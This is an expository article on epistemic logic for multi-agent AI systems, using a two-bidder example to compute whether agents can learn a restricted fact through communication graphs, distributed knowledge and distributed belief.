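# Can a group of AI agents learn a restricted fact? Computing reachable knowledge from communication channels

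## Group knowledge, channels and the question of a restricted fact

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge: what an agent knows, what it knows about the knowledge of others, and what the members of a group know between them. G. H. von Wright began its formal study in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) supplied the interpretation that most logicians still use, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). In the 1980s, computer scientists began using it to reason about networks of machines, each with access to only its own part of the system. A group of AI agents with separate data and duties is such a network.

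Such a group can reveal more than any one member could. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, describe a case in which one agent can match customer numbers to names, another holds a log of purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. Each agent's answer is harmless alone, but anyone who combines the answers learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for heart trouble. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, calls a disclosure "composition" if it needs two or more responses and "inference" if one is enough.

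A restricted fact is a true statement that some or all of the agents in a system are not allowed to learn. The aim is to compute whether any agent could learn it, given what each agent knows at the start and which agents can read from which others. Epistemic logic has definitions precise enough for this, though they idealise the agents a good deal.

### What an agent starts with

A language-model agent is a large language model set up to carry out tasks. It has standing instructions, a context (the text the model uses to produce its next output), tools such as database queries or email, and in some systems a memory that persists between tasks. In *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, the law firm CMS lists tools, as well as planning and reasoning, among the components that agents add to ordinary language-model systems.

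Much of this machinery is unnecessary when the question is what the agent knows. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, require that an agent's knowledge at a given time depend only on its local history, meaning the information it started with and the events it has observed since. Patil and colleagues divide the state of their attacking agent in the same way, into background knowledge and a record of past queries and replies. For a language-model agent, the starting information includes the instructions, any data already in its context or memory, and whatever the model learned in training. For example, a model trained on company filings may already know who owns a firm that the model's operator believes to be anonymous.

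### Two bidders and four possible worlds

Suppose that a public authority has invited bids for a contract and received two. Either company X or company Y owns each bidder. The authority runs three agents:

- The records agent works with the company register and knows whether X or Y owns bidder 1.
- The payments agent handles bank transfers and knows whether X or Y owns bidder 2.
- The reporting agent writes summaries and knows neither.

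The restricted fact is that both bids have one owner.

A possible world is one complete way the relevant facts could be. There are two bidders, and each has one of two possible owners, so there are four worlds. In each world's name below, the first letter stands for the owner of bidder 1 and the second for the owner of bidder 2.

| | X owns bidder 2 | Y owns bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **X owns bidder 1** | XX (one owner) | XY |
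| **Y owns bidder 1** | YX | YY (one owner) |

The records agent can tell only the two rows apart, the payments agent can tell only the two columns apart, and the reporting agent cannot tell any of the four worlds apart. If the actual world is XX, the records agent can narrow the possibilities to XX and XY, and the payments agent can narrow them to XX and YX.

An agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every world that the agent cannot rule out. In symbols, $w \sim_i v$ means that agent $i$, in world $w$, cannot rule out world $v$. Then $K_i\varphi$, "agent $i$ knows $\varphi$", holds in $w$ exactly when $\varphi$ holds in every $v$ with $w \sim_i v$. In XX the records agent knows that X owns bidder 1, because this is true in both XX and XY. It does not know the restricted fact, which is true in XX and false in XY. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the definition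 with Zoe, who cannot see into a yard where a hen always clucks and a dog, if there is one, never barks. Zoe knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog, just as the records agent knows who owns bidder 1 but not who owns bidder 2.

Knowing *whether* something is true differs from knowing *that* it is true. An agent knows whether $p$ when it knows that $p$ or knows that not $p$, written $K_i p \vee K_i \neg p$ (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015, *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*). In all four worlds the records agent knows whether X owns bidder 1. The payments agent can therefore know that the records agent has the answer without knowing what the answer is. The agents in Patil and colleagues' experiments are in a similar position. The paper calls them "schema-aware" but "content-blind" because each knows what sort of table another agent holds but none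 of its entries.

The restricted fact is true in the worlds on the diagonal of the grid. Every row and every column contains one world on the diagonal and one off it, so neither ownership entry alone shows whether the fact is true. If the four worlds are equally likely, learning who owns bidder 1 also leaves the probability of common ownership at one in two. This does not hold in general. If X were known to own nine bidders in ten, the entry "X owns bidder 1" would make common ownership more likely, but still nobody would know it in the sense defined here. Knowledge in this logic has no degrees, so agents may be able to make a good guess about the restricted fact even when the answer is "no".

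The choice of worlds also matters because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard epistemic logic fixes every statement of interest at the outset. The grid does not include a director's name that appears on both bids or a bank account that both firms use. An agent that found either could work out the common owner in a way the model does not cover.

### Which agent can read which

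A communication graph shows which agents can read from which others. Eric Pacuit and Rohit Parikh developed a logic for these graphs in *The Logic of Communication Graphs* (2005) and returned to them in *Reasoning about Communication Graphs* (2007). Papers differ on which way the arrows point, so it is safer to describe each link in words. "Reporting reads records" means that the reporting agent can get information from the records agent. The link does not let information flow the other way.

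The example assumes full disclosure over each link, meaning that a source makes everything it knows available to any agent that reads it. The reader can then rule out every world that the source can rule out. At first, the reporting agent considers all four worlds possible. It reads the records agent and rules out YX and YY, which leaves XX and XY. It then reads the payments agent and rules out XY, which leaves only XX.

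An agent's reachable knowledge is everything it could come to know through some sequence of communications the graph allows. One can find it by hand in a graph with three agents, but larger graphs need a systematic computation.

### Three questions in one

"Can the group learn the restricted fact?" could mean any of the following:

- Does the combined information of the members settle it?
- Can some member come to know it?
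- Can every member come to know it?

Halpern and Moses have a symbol for each of the states of knowledge involved. For a group $G$, $D_G\varphi$ means that someone who knew everything that each member knows would know $\varphi$. This is distributed knowledge, also called pooled knowledge, and in terms of worlds the usual test (it has rivals) is whether $\varphi$ holds in every world that no member can rule out. $S_G\varphi$ means that at least one member knows $\varphi$, and $E_G\varphi$ means that all of them do. Each state implies the weaker one:

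$$E_G\varphi \rightarrow S_G\varphi \rightarrow D_G\varphi$$

If everyone in a group knows a fact, then someone does, and if someone knows it, then the group's pooled information contains it. Neither implication holds in reverse. van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of two mothers, Alice and Betty, whose daughters are each at the playground or the library. A girl who is at the playground without the other must phone her mother, and neither phone rings. Alice can conclude that if her daughter is at the playground, then so is Betty's, and Betty can conclude the converse. Together, these conclusions imply that the girls are in the same place. Neither mother knows this alone, but both would know it if they shared their conclusions, though they still would not know which place it is.

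The bidders behave the same way. In the table below, the actual world is XX, the group consists of all three agents, and each row adds one link to those in the row above. The middle columns list the worlds each agent cannot rule out after all the reading the graph allows.

| Link added | Reporting | Records | Payments | Combined information settles it? | Some agent can know it? | Every agent can know it? |
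|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | XX, XY | XX, YX | Yes | No | No |
| Reporting reads records | XX, XY | XX, XY | XX, YX | Yes | No | No |
| Reporting reads payments | XX | XX, XY | XX, YX | Yes | Yes | No |
| Records reads payments | XX | XX | XX, YX | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payments reads records | XX | XX | XX | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The column on combined information never changes, because it depends on what the agents hold, not on the links between them. With the first link, the reporting agent learns who owns bidder 1, but no agent learns the restricted fact yet. With the second, the reporting agent has both entries and knows that they match. The two agents that supplied the entries learn nothing, since they read nobody. If the records agent can also read the payments agent, it knows of the match too. All three know only once the payments agent can read either the records agent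 or the reporting agent.

*Comparing Knowledge* (2025) presents a logic for comparing what different groups know, in which an individual's knowledge is the distributed knowledge of a group with one member. Under full disclosure, an agent that reads two others comes to know what the three of them knew jointly. We can therefore determine whether some member can learn the fact by checking whether it follows from the combined information of any of the smaller groups picked out by the links in the graph.

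Which of the three answers matters depends on whom the restriction covers. If the authority bars only the reporting agent from learning of common ownership, it can let the records agent read the payments agent and give the reporting agent no links. One member then learns the fact without breaking the restriction. If the authority bars all three agents, any one of them learning the fact breaks the restriction. A "no" on combined information is the most useful answer, because no links among the three can then reveal the fact unless new information comes in from outside. A "yes" means only that the agents' combined information reveals the fact, and whether any agent learns it depends on the links.

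Halpern and Moses use the term "fact discovery" for the step from distributed knowledge to knowledge that some or all members actually have, and they treat this step as useful. In their example, a set of processes has deadlocked, each waiting for another. The system has distributed knowledge of the deadlock, and a detection algorithm brings that knowledge to at least one machine. When a fact is restricted, the designer wants to prevent this same step. The paper also covers a limiting case in which all the processors share one memory and their knowledge depends on its contents, so all the levels of knowledge coincide. If the three agents kept their entries in one common file and knew only what it contained, the three questions would have the same answer.

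*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) applies these definitions to how AI agents are connected. According to the paper, when agents observe different aspects of a case, their distributed knowledge can be rich even though the knowledge they all have is limited to their shared initial input. In the top row of the table, for example, the agents' pooled information identifies the world exactly, but the only facts all three agents know are those true in all four worlds.

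Common knowledge is a still stronger state, in which everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. It matters when agents must coordinate their actions. But a restriction is breached if even one barred agent knows the fact, whether or not any other agent is aware of it.

### Perfect reasoners who are never wrong

If knowledge is defined as truth in all the worlds an agent cannot rule out, then an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Logicians call this logical omniscience. It arises because a conclusion is true in every world where its premises are true, so an agent that knows the premises must also know the conclusion. Hintikka saw the difficulty in 1962. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he objected that "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q".

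The two bidders' missing step is only a comparison of two letters, but a language-model agent could have both entries in its context, pages apart, and never compare them. The idealisation becomes extreme with harder inferences. An agent that reads the product of two large primes counts as knowing both primes, although finding them may take more computation than anyone has. The plain form of this logic therefore cannot represent a secret protected only by the difficulty of a calculation. One repair is awareness logic, in which the definition describes *implicit* knowledge, and *explicit* knowledge also requires the agent to be aware of the statement.

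Overstating the agents' reasoning ability makes a security test more cautious. If a perfect reasoner could not derive the restricted fact from an agent's information, a weaker reasoner with the same information cannot either. Finding that a perfect reasoner could derive it is less informative, because this shows that the information is sufficient but not whether a given model would draw the conclusion.

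The other idealisation is that agents know only truths. Halpern and Moses call this the knowledge axiom, $K_i\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, and note that philosophers usually use it to distinguish knowledge from belief. It means that an agent never rules out the actual world. But real registers go out of date, and language models make mistakes. Suppose X owns bidder 2 and has sold bidder 1 to Y, but the register still shows X as the owner of bidder 1. The reporting agent reads both sources and wrongly concludes that the bids have one owner. It has learned no restricted fact, because the conclusion is false, but it may well put the claim in its summary.

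If Y owns both bidders and both sources wrongly show X, the reporting agent again concludes that the bids have one owner. This time the conclusion is true, because the two errors cancel out. But the agent has ruled out the actual world, YY, so by the definition it does not *know* the restricted fact. This is unlikely to reassure the authority. If its rule is that the reporting agent must not come to believe or assert common ownership on any grounds, it needs a model of belief, in which an agent's information may be false and logicians usually require only that the information be consistent.

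## What a group knows jointly before anyone speaks

Under the usual definition of distributed knowledge, a short calculation shows whether a group's combined information settles a restricted fact. But logicians disagree about whether a group could always reach the result by talking, and the calculation does not work if members hold conflicting beliefs.

### Intersecting what the members cannot tell apart

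Each agent's relation $\sim_i$ links the worlds it cannot tell apart, and the relation for a group $G$ keeps only the links that all its members share:

$$\sim_G \;=\; \bigcap_{i\in G}\sim_i$$

A group $G$ can tell two worlds apart if any one of its members can. The formula $D_G\varphi$ holds in a world $w$ exactly when $\varphi$ holds in every world $v$ that the group can't tell apart from $w$, written $w \sim_G v$.

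In the example of the two bidders, the records agent's relation links XX with XY, and YX with YY. The payments agent's relation links XX with YX, and XY with YY. No two different worlds are linked in both relations, so the pair's relation links each world only to itself. The pair's combined information therefore identifies the actual world and settles whether both bids have one owner. The reporting agent cannot tell any of the worlds apart, so adding it to the pair changes nothing. A group of only the records and reporting agents has the same relation as the records agent alone. That relation still links XX with XY, so the group's information does not settle whether both bids have one owner.

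Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, list the axioms for this operator:

- $D_G(\varphi\to\psi)\to(D_G\varphi\to D_G\psi)$. Pooled knowledge includes what follows from it.
- $D_G\varphi\to\varphi$. Pooled knowledge is true.
- $\neg D_G\varphi\to D_G\neg D_G\varphi$. If the pooled information does not settle $\varphi$, the group has distributed knowledge of that too.
- $D_{\{i\}}\varphi\leftrightarrow K_i\varphi$. For a group of one, distributed knowledge is ordinary knowledge.
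- $D_G\varphi\to D_H\varphi$ whenever $G\subseteq H$. A larger group never knows less.

Together with the standard axioms for individual knowledge, these are enough to prove every statement about individual and distributed knowledge that holds in all models. The last axiom, group monotonicity, matters most for a restricted fact. Each new member adds a relation to the intersection, which can remove links but never create them. So if all the agents together lack distributed knowledge of the fact, every smaller group lacks it too, and none of those groups needs a separate calculation.

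### Only what members can state

*Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed (Neither Is It Always Implicit)* (van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, 1995) argues for a stricter concept of group knowledge. In its example, three computer scientists are working on a theorem. One has proved a first lemma, another a second, and the third has proved that the two lemmas together imply the theorem. They could put the proof together if they met at a conference. If they had no way to combine what they know, the paper argues, it would be unclear why anyone should say that the group has the proof.

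This leads to the "full communication" definition, under which a group knows $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ follows logically from all the statements that at least one member knows. The definition excludes statements that mention distributed knowledge, since they would make it circular. Anything a group knows in this sense is also distributed knowledge by the intersection definition, but the converse can fail. Van der Hoek and colleagues showed this with a model of six worlds. *Exploring Logical Perspectives on Distributed Information and its Dynamics* (Roelofsen, 2005) gives a four-world model with exactly the same shape as the bidders' grid.

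The grid becomes the counterexample if the agents' language is too limited to name X or Y. Suppose it has only one basic statement, $p$, for "both bids have one owner", along with "not", "and" and "agent $i$ knows that". In every world, each agent considers at least one world possible where $p$ is true and at least one where it is false. As a result, the two worlds on the diagonal satisfy exactly the same statements of this language, and so do the two worlds off it. If the actual world is XX, whatever the records agent knows is true in both XX and XY, and therefore in all four worlds. The same holds for the payments agent. Neither agent can say anything that rules out a world, so $p$ does not follow from their statements. Yet intersecting their relations still leaves only XX, where $p$ is true.

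Roelofsen attributes the gap to worlds that an agent can rule out even though every statement it knows is true in them. For instance, the records agent can rule out YX, but every statement it knows in the reduced language is true there.

The two definitions agree if the model has finitely many worlds and, for any two of them, some statement is true in one and false in the other. Van der Hoek and colleagues proved this and found counterexamples when either condition is missing. The grid meets both conditions once the agents can say "X owns bidder 1". Roelofsen later showed that the definitions agree in a model if and only if every statement consistent with the members' collected statements is true in some world that no member can rule out.

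### Twelve definitions and five notions

Both definitions leave open how the pooling happens. Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, vary four things:

- whether members share statements or pass on their information in some other way
- whether each member contributes one statement or a set, which may be infinite
- whether they contribute simultaneously or in turn
- whether one member has to learn the fact or all of them do

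The sensible combinations give twelve definitions, which the proofs reduce to five distinct notions. The table lists these from hardest to easiest to satisfy, and each notion implies those below it.

| What the members share | Definitions that coincide |
|---|---|
| One statement each | Four: simultaneously or in turn, one or all must learn |
| Sets of statements, and all must learn | Two: simultaneously, or in an endless sequence |
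| Sets of statements, and one must learn | Two: simultaneously, or in an endless sequence |
| Sets of statements, in a sequence that can go on even after infinitely many turns | Two: one or all must learn |
| Their information itself, without statements | Two: one or all must learn |

The top row is equivalent to full communication, and the bottom row is the intersection definition.

Many of the definitions coincide because agents can make conditional statements. Suppose each agent may make one statement, all speak at once, and only the records agent has to learn the fact. The records agent could say, "X owns bidder 1, and if X also owns bidder 2, both bids have one owner." Once the payments agent's statement arrives, everyone can draw the conclusion, so requiring all of them to learn the fact is no stricter than requiring only the records agent to learn it. Taking turns wouldn't let them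 learn more, because an agent that would have relied on an earlier speaker's statement can put that statement after an "if" and speak at the same time.

The middle rows differ only in models with infinitely many facts. In one of Galimullin and Kuijer's examples, agent $a$ knows an infinite list of yes-or-no facts, $b$ knows another such list, and $r$ is true if the lists match at every position. The agents can establish $r$ by sharing their entire lists, but no single finite statement from each is enough. In a finite model where every world has its own description, the top and bottom rows agree, so all the rows between them agree too and there is only one notion of distributed knowledge.

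### Merged databases and exchanged text

The intersection definition is the natural choice for agents that merge their databases. Galimullin and Kuijer list merged databases and merged neural networks among the ways to pool information without putting it into statements. *Group Knowledge of Hypothetical Values* (2025) likewise says that an agent that gains access to another's knowledge base ends up with the pair's distributed knowledge. If the records agent could open the payments agent's tables, it would learn who owns bidder 2, whether or not the agents' messages could express that fact.

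Agents that exchange text are closer to full communication, because they pass on only what they put into words. But English has far more words than the reduced language above. If a designer modelled the bidders with $p$ as the only basic statement, the full-communication test would give "no", and the actual agents could prove it wrong with two messages naming X. Such a "no" is only as reliable as the match between the model's vocabulary and what the agents can write. It may hold for agents restricted to a fixed message format, which experiments can test.

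An agent may also have information that it can use but not express, such as a pattern in its model's weights that helps it recognise a company's invoices. The agent could not pass this information to another agent in text, but it might be able to by sharing the weights. Under the intersection definition, this information is part of the pool as long as the model of possible worlds includes it.

For a restricted fact, the intersection definition is safer to start with. Every other definition in the table implies it, so if it gives "no", they all do. If it gives "yes", the full-communication definition can help determine whether the messages the agents are able to send could convey the fact. That second result is no longer valid if someone later gives the agents a common database.

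### What was true before the pooling

Ågotnes and Wáng reject the common description of distributed knowledge as what the members could come to know by communicating. Their counterexample is the sentence "$p$ is true and agent 1 does not know it".

In the grid, let $p$ be "X owns bidder 2" and let the records agent be agent 1. If the actual world is XX, the sentence is true. The payments agent knows it is true, since it knows who owns bidder 2 and that the records agent does not know. By group monotonicity, the two agents therefore have distributed knowledge of the sentence. But if the payments agent passes on what it knows, the records agent learns that X owns bidder 2, and the sentence becomes false. The records agent can never know the sentence, however much the two communicate. Both agents can know afterwards that it *was* true. Galimullin and Kuijer read all twelve of their definitions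 this way, as saying that the group can discover that $\varphi$ held before the members combined their knowledge.

To describe the situation afterwards, Ågotnes and Wáng add a resolution operator. $R_G\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true once the members of $G$ have shared all their information with one another. The operator changes the model by giving every member the group's relation and leaving everyone else's relation alone:

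$$\sim_i' \;=\; \begin{cases}\bigcap_{j\in G}\sim_j & \text{if } i\in G\\ \sim_i & \text{if } i\notin G\end{cases}$$

The outsiders know that the sharing took place but not what the members learned, as when people see a group go into a closed meeting. If the records and payments agents pool their information, each can identify the actual world, while the reporting agent still considers all four worlds possible. But the reporting agent learns that the records agent now knows whether both bids have one owner, because the records agent knows this in all four worlds.

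For a member $i$ of $G$, the link between the two operators is

$$R_G K_i\varphi \;\leftrightarrow\; D_G R_G\varphi$$

In words, a member will know $\varphi$ after the pooling exactly when the group has distributed knowledge beforehand that $\varphi$ will be true afterwards. When $\varphi$ is a plain fact that pooling does not change, such as who owns a company, the right-hand side is $D_G\varphi$, and the popular description of distributed knowledge is correct. That description fails only when the restricted fact is about what agents know. For example, an authority might forbid anyone to learn that the records agent does not know who owns bidder 2. Pooling could make that statement false, and then nobody could know it, even though it was distributed knowledge at the start.

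### When the members disagree

So far, no agent has ruled out the actual world. Suppose now that Y has recently bought bidder 1 from X and owns both bidders, so the actual world is YY. The register still shows X as the owner of bidder 1. The payments agent correctly identifies Y as the owner of bidder 2, and the reporting agent has read a notice of the sale.

| Agent | Information | Worlds left open |
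|---|---|---|
| Records | X owns bidder 1 (false) | XX, XY |
| Payments | Y owns bidder 2 | XY, YY |
| Reporting | Y owns bidder 1 | YX, YY |

No world appears in all three rows, so none remains. A statement counts as believed if it is true in every remaining world, and with no worlds left, every statement meets that condition. The group "believes" both that the bids have one owner and that they do not, and the test would give "yes" for any restricted fact.

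Lindqvist, Velázquez-Quesada and Ågotnes (2024), in *Variations on distributed belief*, avoid the collapse by looking at maximally consistent subgroups, which are groups whose information is consistent but would conflict if any other member joined. Here the two such subgroups are the records and payments agents, who together arrive at XY, and the payments and reporting agents, who together arrive at YY. The full group has *cautious* distributed belief in a statement if every such subgroup believes it, and *bold* distributed belief if at least one does. The group therefore has cautious distributed belief that Y owns bidder 2, but none about whether the bids have one owner. It has bold distributed belief both that they do, because the payments and reporting agents believe so, and that they don't, because the records and payments agents believe that.

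Bold belief is safer than cautious belief for protecting a secret, despite the names. Two of the agents can work out the true answer together, but cautious belief misses this because the third agent has an out-of-date entry. Cautious belief differs from standard distributed belief only when some information is false. *Cautious Distributed Belief* (2022) states that the two are equivalent in models where no agent ever rules out the actual world.

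Another approach is to weigh the conflicting items. Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) give each agent a set of beliefs with numerical strengths and merge the sets by adding up the strengths. Each world has a penalty equal to the total strength of the beliefs that are false in it, and the group believes a statement to degree $k$ if the statement is true in every world with a penalty of at most $k$. Suppose the register entry has strength 2, and the payment record and the notice have strength 3 each. The penalties are then 2 for YY, 3 for XY, 5 for YX and 6 for XX. At degree 2 only YY remains, so the group believes that the bids have one owner. At degree 3 XY is also included, so the group no longer believes this. The lowest penalty also measures the disagreement, since the group would have to discard beliefs with a total strength of 2 to become consistent.

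The result depends heavily on the weights. If the register entry had strength 4, XY would be the world with the lowest penalty, and the group would wrongly conclude that the owners differ. The payments and reporting agents could still reach the correct conclusion on their own.

*Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024) merges only what the agents have observed and infers the unseen values from the merged record. Observations of a single course of events cannot contradict one another. "X owned bidder 1 in March" and "Y bought bidder 1 in June" are compatible, but the undated beliefs that agents might form from them contradict each other.

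These repairs change what counts as group belief. *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* (Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes, 2025) starts from evidence and gives up group monotonicity. In its models, an agent has hard evidence, which is certain, and soft evidence, which may be false. The agent believes a statement if it has evidence for it that is consistent with all its other evidence. It knows the statement if that supporting evidence is also true. This knowledge is fallible because new evidence can undermine it.

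In their example, Charles is on trial for murder. He is guilty if he either committed the killing or intended it, and in fact he did both. Alice, the jury foreperson, has true evidence of intent and a false alibi from a friend of Charles. Detective Bob has a true statement from a drunken eyewitness and love letters that Charles forged to suggest that he had no motive. Alice's two pieces of evidence are compatible, since Charles could have intended the killing without carrying it out, so she knows that he is guilty. Bob knows it too, by similar reasoning. When they pool their evidence, the false alibi and the forged letters form a consistent case for innocence. The evidence for guilt now conflicts with some of their other evidence, and neither Alice nor Bob knows, or even believes, that Charles is guilty.

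Other logicians had treated such cases as a defect and proposed definitions that restore monotonicity. Baltag and colleagues reply that agents cannot share just their knowledge, because they cannot tell which of their well-supported beliefs are true. The best they can do is share all their evidence. The paper proves that after they do so, each member knows exactly what the group knew beforehand under the definition. A weaker form of monotonicity still holds. If one member knows a statement and the full group would still believe it after pooling their evidence, the group knows it. Dos Santos Gomes (2025) wrote programs that check statements about evidence in models of this kind (*Virtual Group Knowledge on Topological Evidence Models*), so the approach can be automated.

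Without monotonicity, a designer can't show that a restricted fact is unknown to every group by testing only the full group. Alice and Bob each know that Charles is guilty, but jointly they do not. Testing the full group is still enough for hard evidence, because larger groups never know less. When the agents rely on registers, notices and other sources that may be wrong, the designer has to test each group separately, which means seven groups for three agents and more than a million for twenty.

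## Who can learn what on a fixed communication graph

Distributed knowledge sets an upper limit on what a group could learn by pooling its information, but it ignores who can read whom. Pacuit and Parikh's logic of communication graphs takes this into account. For ordinary facts about the world, it gives a short calculation. We find every agent whose information can reach the agent in question, directly or through others, and check whether their combined initial knowledge settles the fact.

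### Atoms, readings and legal histories

The logic starts with a finite set of basic true-or-false statements called atoms. The bidders need only two atoms, $x_1$ for "X owns bidder 1" and $x_2$ for "X owns bidder 2". If an atom is false, Y owns that bidder. The restricted fact, that both bidders have the same owner, is $x_1 \leftrightarrow x_2$, which holds when the atoms are both true or both false.

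Each agent $i$ starts out knowing the truth values of its own set of atoms, $At_i$. This set is $\{x_1\}$ for the records agent, $\{x_2\}$ for the payments agent and empty for the reporting agent. Every agent also knows which atoms the others start with, though not their values.

A communication event $(i,j,\varphi)$ means that agent $i$ reads the statement $\varphi$ from agent $j$. The statement can be an atom or a combination of atoms using "not", "and" and "or", but it cannot be about what agents know. Pacuit and Parikh compare $j$ to someone who keeps a website that always contains everything they know, including what they have learned from other sites, and that $i$ can visit without $j$ noticing.

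A history is a finite sequence of these events. It is legal if, at every event, the graph lets $i$ read $j$ and $j$ already knows $\varphi$. For example, the reporting agent can't read "both bids have one owner" from the records agent until the records agent has found out who owns bidder 2.

Agents see only their own readings. They can therefore be unsure about which communications have taken place as well as about the facts, and the logic describes a situation by a pair $(w,H)$, where $w$ is a possible world and $H$ is a legal history. Agent $i$ cannot tell $(w,H)$ from $(v,H')$ if it starts with the same values in both and has made the same readings in the same order. The two main operators are:

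- $K_i\varphi$, "agent $i$ knows $\varphi$", holds at $(w,H)$ if $\varphi$ holds at every legal pair that $i$ cannot tell from $(w,H)$.
- $\Diamond\varphi$, "$\varphi$ holds after some permitted communications", holds at $(w,H)$ if $\varphi$ holds at $(w,H')$ for some legal history $H'$ that continues $H$.

Agent $i$ can learn $\varphi$ exactly when $\Diamond K_i\varphi$ is true at the start. A third operator is $\Box$, where $\Box\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds after every sequence of permitted communications.

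### Why further reading eventually adds nothing

These definitions look circular because whether a history is legal depends on what agents know, and what they know depends on which histories are legal, including some longer than the history being checked. There are also infinitely many histories, because an agent can read the same statement any number of times.

Pacuit and Parikh show that deleting a repeated reading from a history leaves the same formulas true. An agent who reads the same statement from the same source again has already ruled out every world the statement excludes, and no other agent sees the reading. With $k$ atoms there are only $2^{2^k}$ statements that differ in meaning, so there are at most $n^2 \cdot 2^{2^k}$ different possible readings among $n$ agents, and only finitely many histories contain no repeats.

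A history is maximal if it is legal and includes every reading that could legally take place. The central theorem is that no reading after a maximal history changes the truth of any formula in the logic. Any two maximal histories that start in the same world lead to the same result, whatever the order of the readings.

Suppose that the actual world is XX and the only links let the reporting agent read the records and payments agents. The records agent knows exactly four statements that differ in meaning:

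- X owns bidder 1.
- X owns at least one of the bidders.
- X owns bidder 1 or Y owns bidder 2.
- The trivial statement that is true in every world.

The payments agent also knows four, so a maximal history without repeats has eight readings. After that, the reporting agent has nothing left to learn.

The theorem makes the logic decidable, which means a program can settle any question expressed in it by checking a finite number of histories, though that number can be enormous. With three agents and two atoms, the formula allows at most 144 readings. With five agents and five atoms, it allows about 107 billion, and a history can be any ordered selection of them. Pacuit and Parikh (2005) acknowledge that the number of histories is "quite large". They note that the procedure would be faster if agents could read only single atoms, but even then its bound is nondeterministic exponential time, which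 is impractical for large systems. They also don't give a complete axiom system to reason from instead, as Kane and Naumov (2013) point out in *Epistemic Logic for Communication Chains*.

### From the theorem to a test

For a plain fact about the world, we can skip the histories altogether. Let $R(i)$ be the set containing agent $i$ and every agent that it can read directly or through others. Then, for any true statement $\varphi$ built from atoms:

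$$\Diamond K_i\varphi \text{ holds at the start} \iff \text{the values of the atoms in } \bigcup_{j\in R(i)} At_j \text{ settle } \varphi$$

A "yes" is correct because a chain of links leads from $i$ to each agent in $R(i)$, and the values of that agent's atoms can travel back along the chain. The agent just before it in the chain can read the values, the agent before that can read them in turn, and so on until they reach $i$. After a maximal history, $i$ knows the values of all the atoms in the union and everything that follows from them.

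The answer is "no" if the atoms in the union do not settle $\varphi$. In that case, some world $v$ agrees with the actual world on all those atoms, but $\varphi$ is false in $v$. Take any legal history and delete the readings made by agents outside $R(i)$. The agents in $R(i)$ read only one another, so the deletions do not affect them. All the agents involved in the remaining readings start with the same values in $v$ as in the actual world, so the same readings would be legal in $v$, and $i$ would see the same things. Therefore $i$ can never rule out $v$ or know $\varphi$.

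This second argument covers every legal history, including those in which agents pass on very little, so a "no" holds even without full disclosure. But a "yes" depends on each agent along the chain making the necessary information available.

The same test works when agents start with information that isn't a list of atoms. Under full disclosure, an agent that reads another gains the distributed knowledge of the two. *Learning and Knowledge in Social Networks* (Carrington, 2013) states this as a law for an agent that tells everything it knows. Repeating this along the links gives $i$ the distributed knowledge of $R(i)$, so we can intersect relations as before, but only those of the agents in $R(i)$.

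When the reporting agent reads the other two and they read nobody, only its union contains both atoms. The test therefore gives the same result as the earlier table, that only the reporting agent can learn whether the bids have one owner. Now suppose the authority lets the records agent read the reporting agent's summaries to check them for errors. The records agent still has no direct link to the payments agent but can reach it through the reporting agent, so under full disclosure the test now gives "yes" for the records agent too.

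### An agent that must learn the fact first

Suppose the authority adds two agents to its system. An audit agent, which starts with no ownership information, reads the records and payments agents. A scheduling agent knows when the contract must start and reads the payments agent to plan transfers. The reporting agent now reads only the audit agent.

| Agent | Reads directly | Agents it can reach | Starting facts combined | Can learn whether the bids have one owner? |
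|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Nobody | None | Owner of bidder 1 | No |
| Payments | Nobody | None | Owner of bidder 2 | No |
| Scheduling | Payments | Payments | Start date, owner of bidder 2 | No |
| Audit | Records, payments | Records, payments | Owners of both bidders | Yes |
| Reporting | Audit | Audit, records, payments | Owners of both bidders | Yes |

The reporting agent has no information of its own and gets everything from the audit agent. Whatever it learns about the bidders, the audit agent must already know. Pacuit and Parikh express this kind of dependence with an example about the US president and the director of the CIA. An operative called Bob knows where Osama bin Laden is, and the president can find out only through the director. With $\varphi$ for the restricted fact, the same formula for the bidders is

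$$\neg K_{\text{reporting}}\varphi \;\wedge\; \Box\,(K_{\text{reporting}}\varphi \rightarrow K_{\text{audit}}\varphi)$$

The reporting agent doesn't know the fact now, and after any permitted communications it will know it only if the audit agent does.

A designer could find agents like this by deleting one agent at a time and rerunning the test. If deleting the audit agent changes the result for the reporting agent from "yes" to "no", some necessary information must come from or through the audit agent. But this does not show that the audit agent must learn the restricted fact itself. Suppose the reporting agent starts out knowing who owns bidder 2, and the audit agent loses its link to the payments agent. The reporting agent still depends on the audit agent to tell it who owns bidder 1. It can then work out the restricted fact, but the audit agent cannot.

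Splitting the work between intermediaries has a similar effect. If one audit agent reads only the records agent, a second reads only the payments agent, and the reporting agent reads both audit agents, then the reporting agent can learn that the bids have one owner, but neither audit agent can. Pacuit and Parikh discuss a related case in which $i$ can reach $j$ only through two parallel intermediaries. Agent $i$ can learn a fact from $j$ without the first intermediary learning it, or without the second learning it, but not unless the two jointly know it. Monitoring each intermediary separately for the restricted fact could therefore fail to detect that it was passed on.

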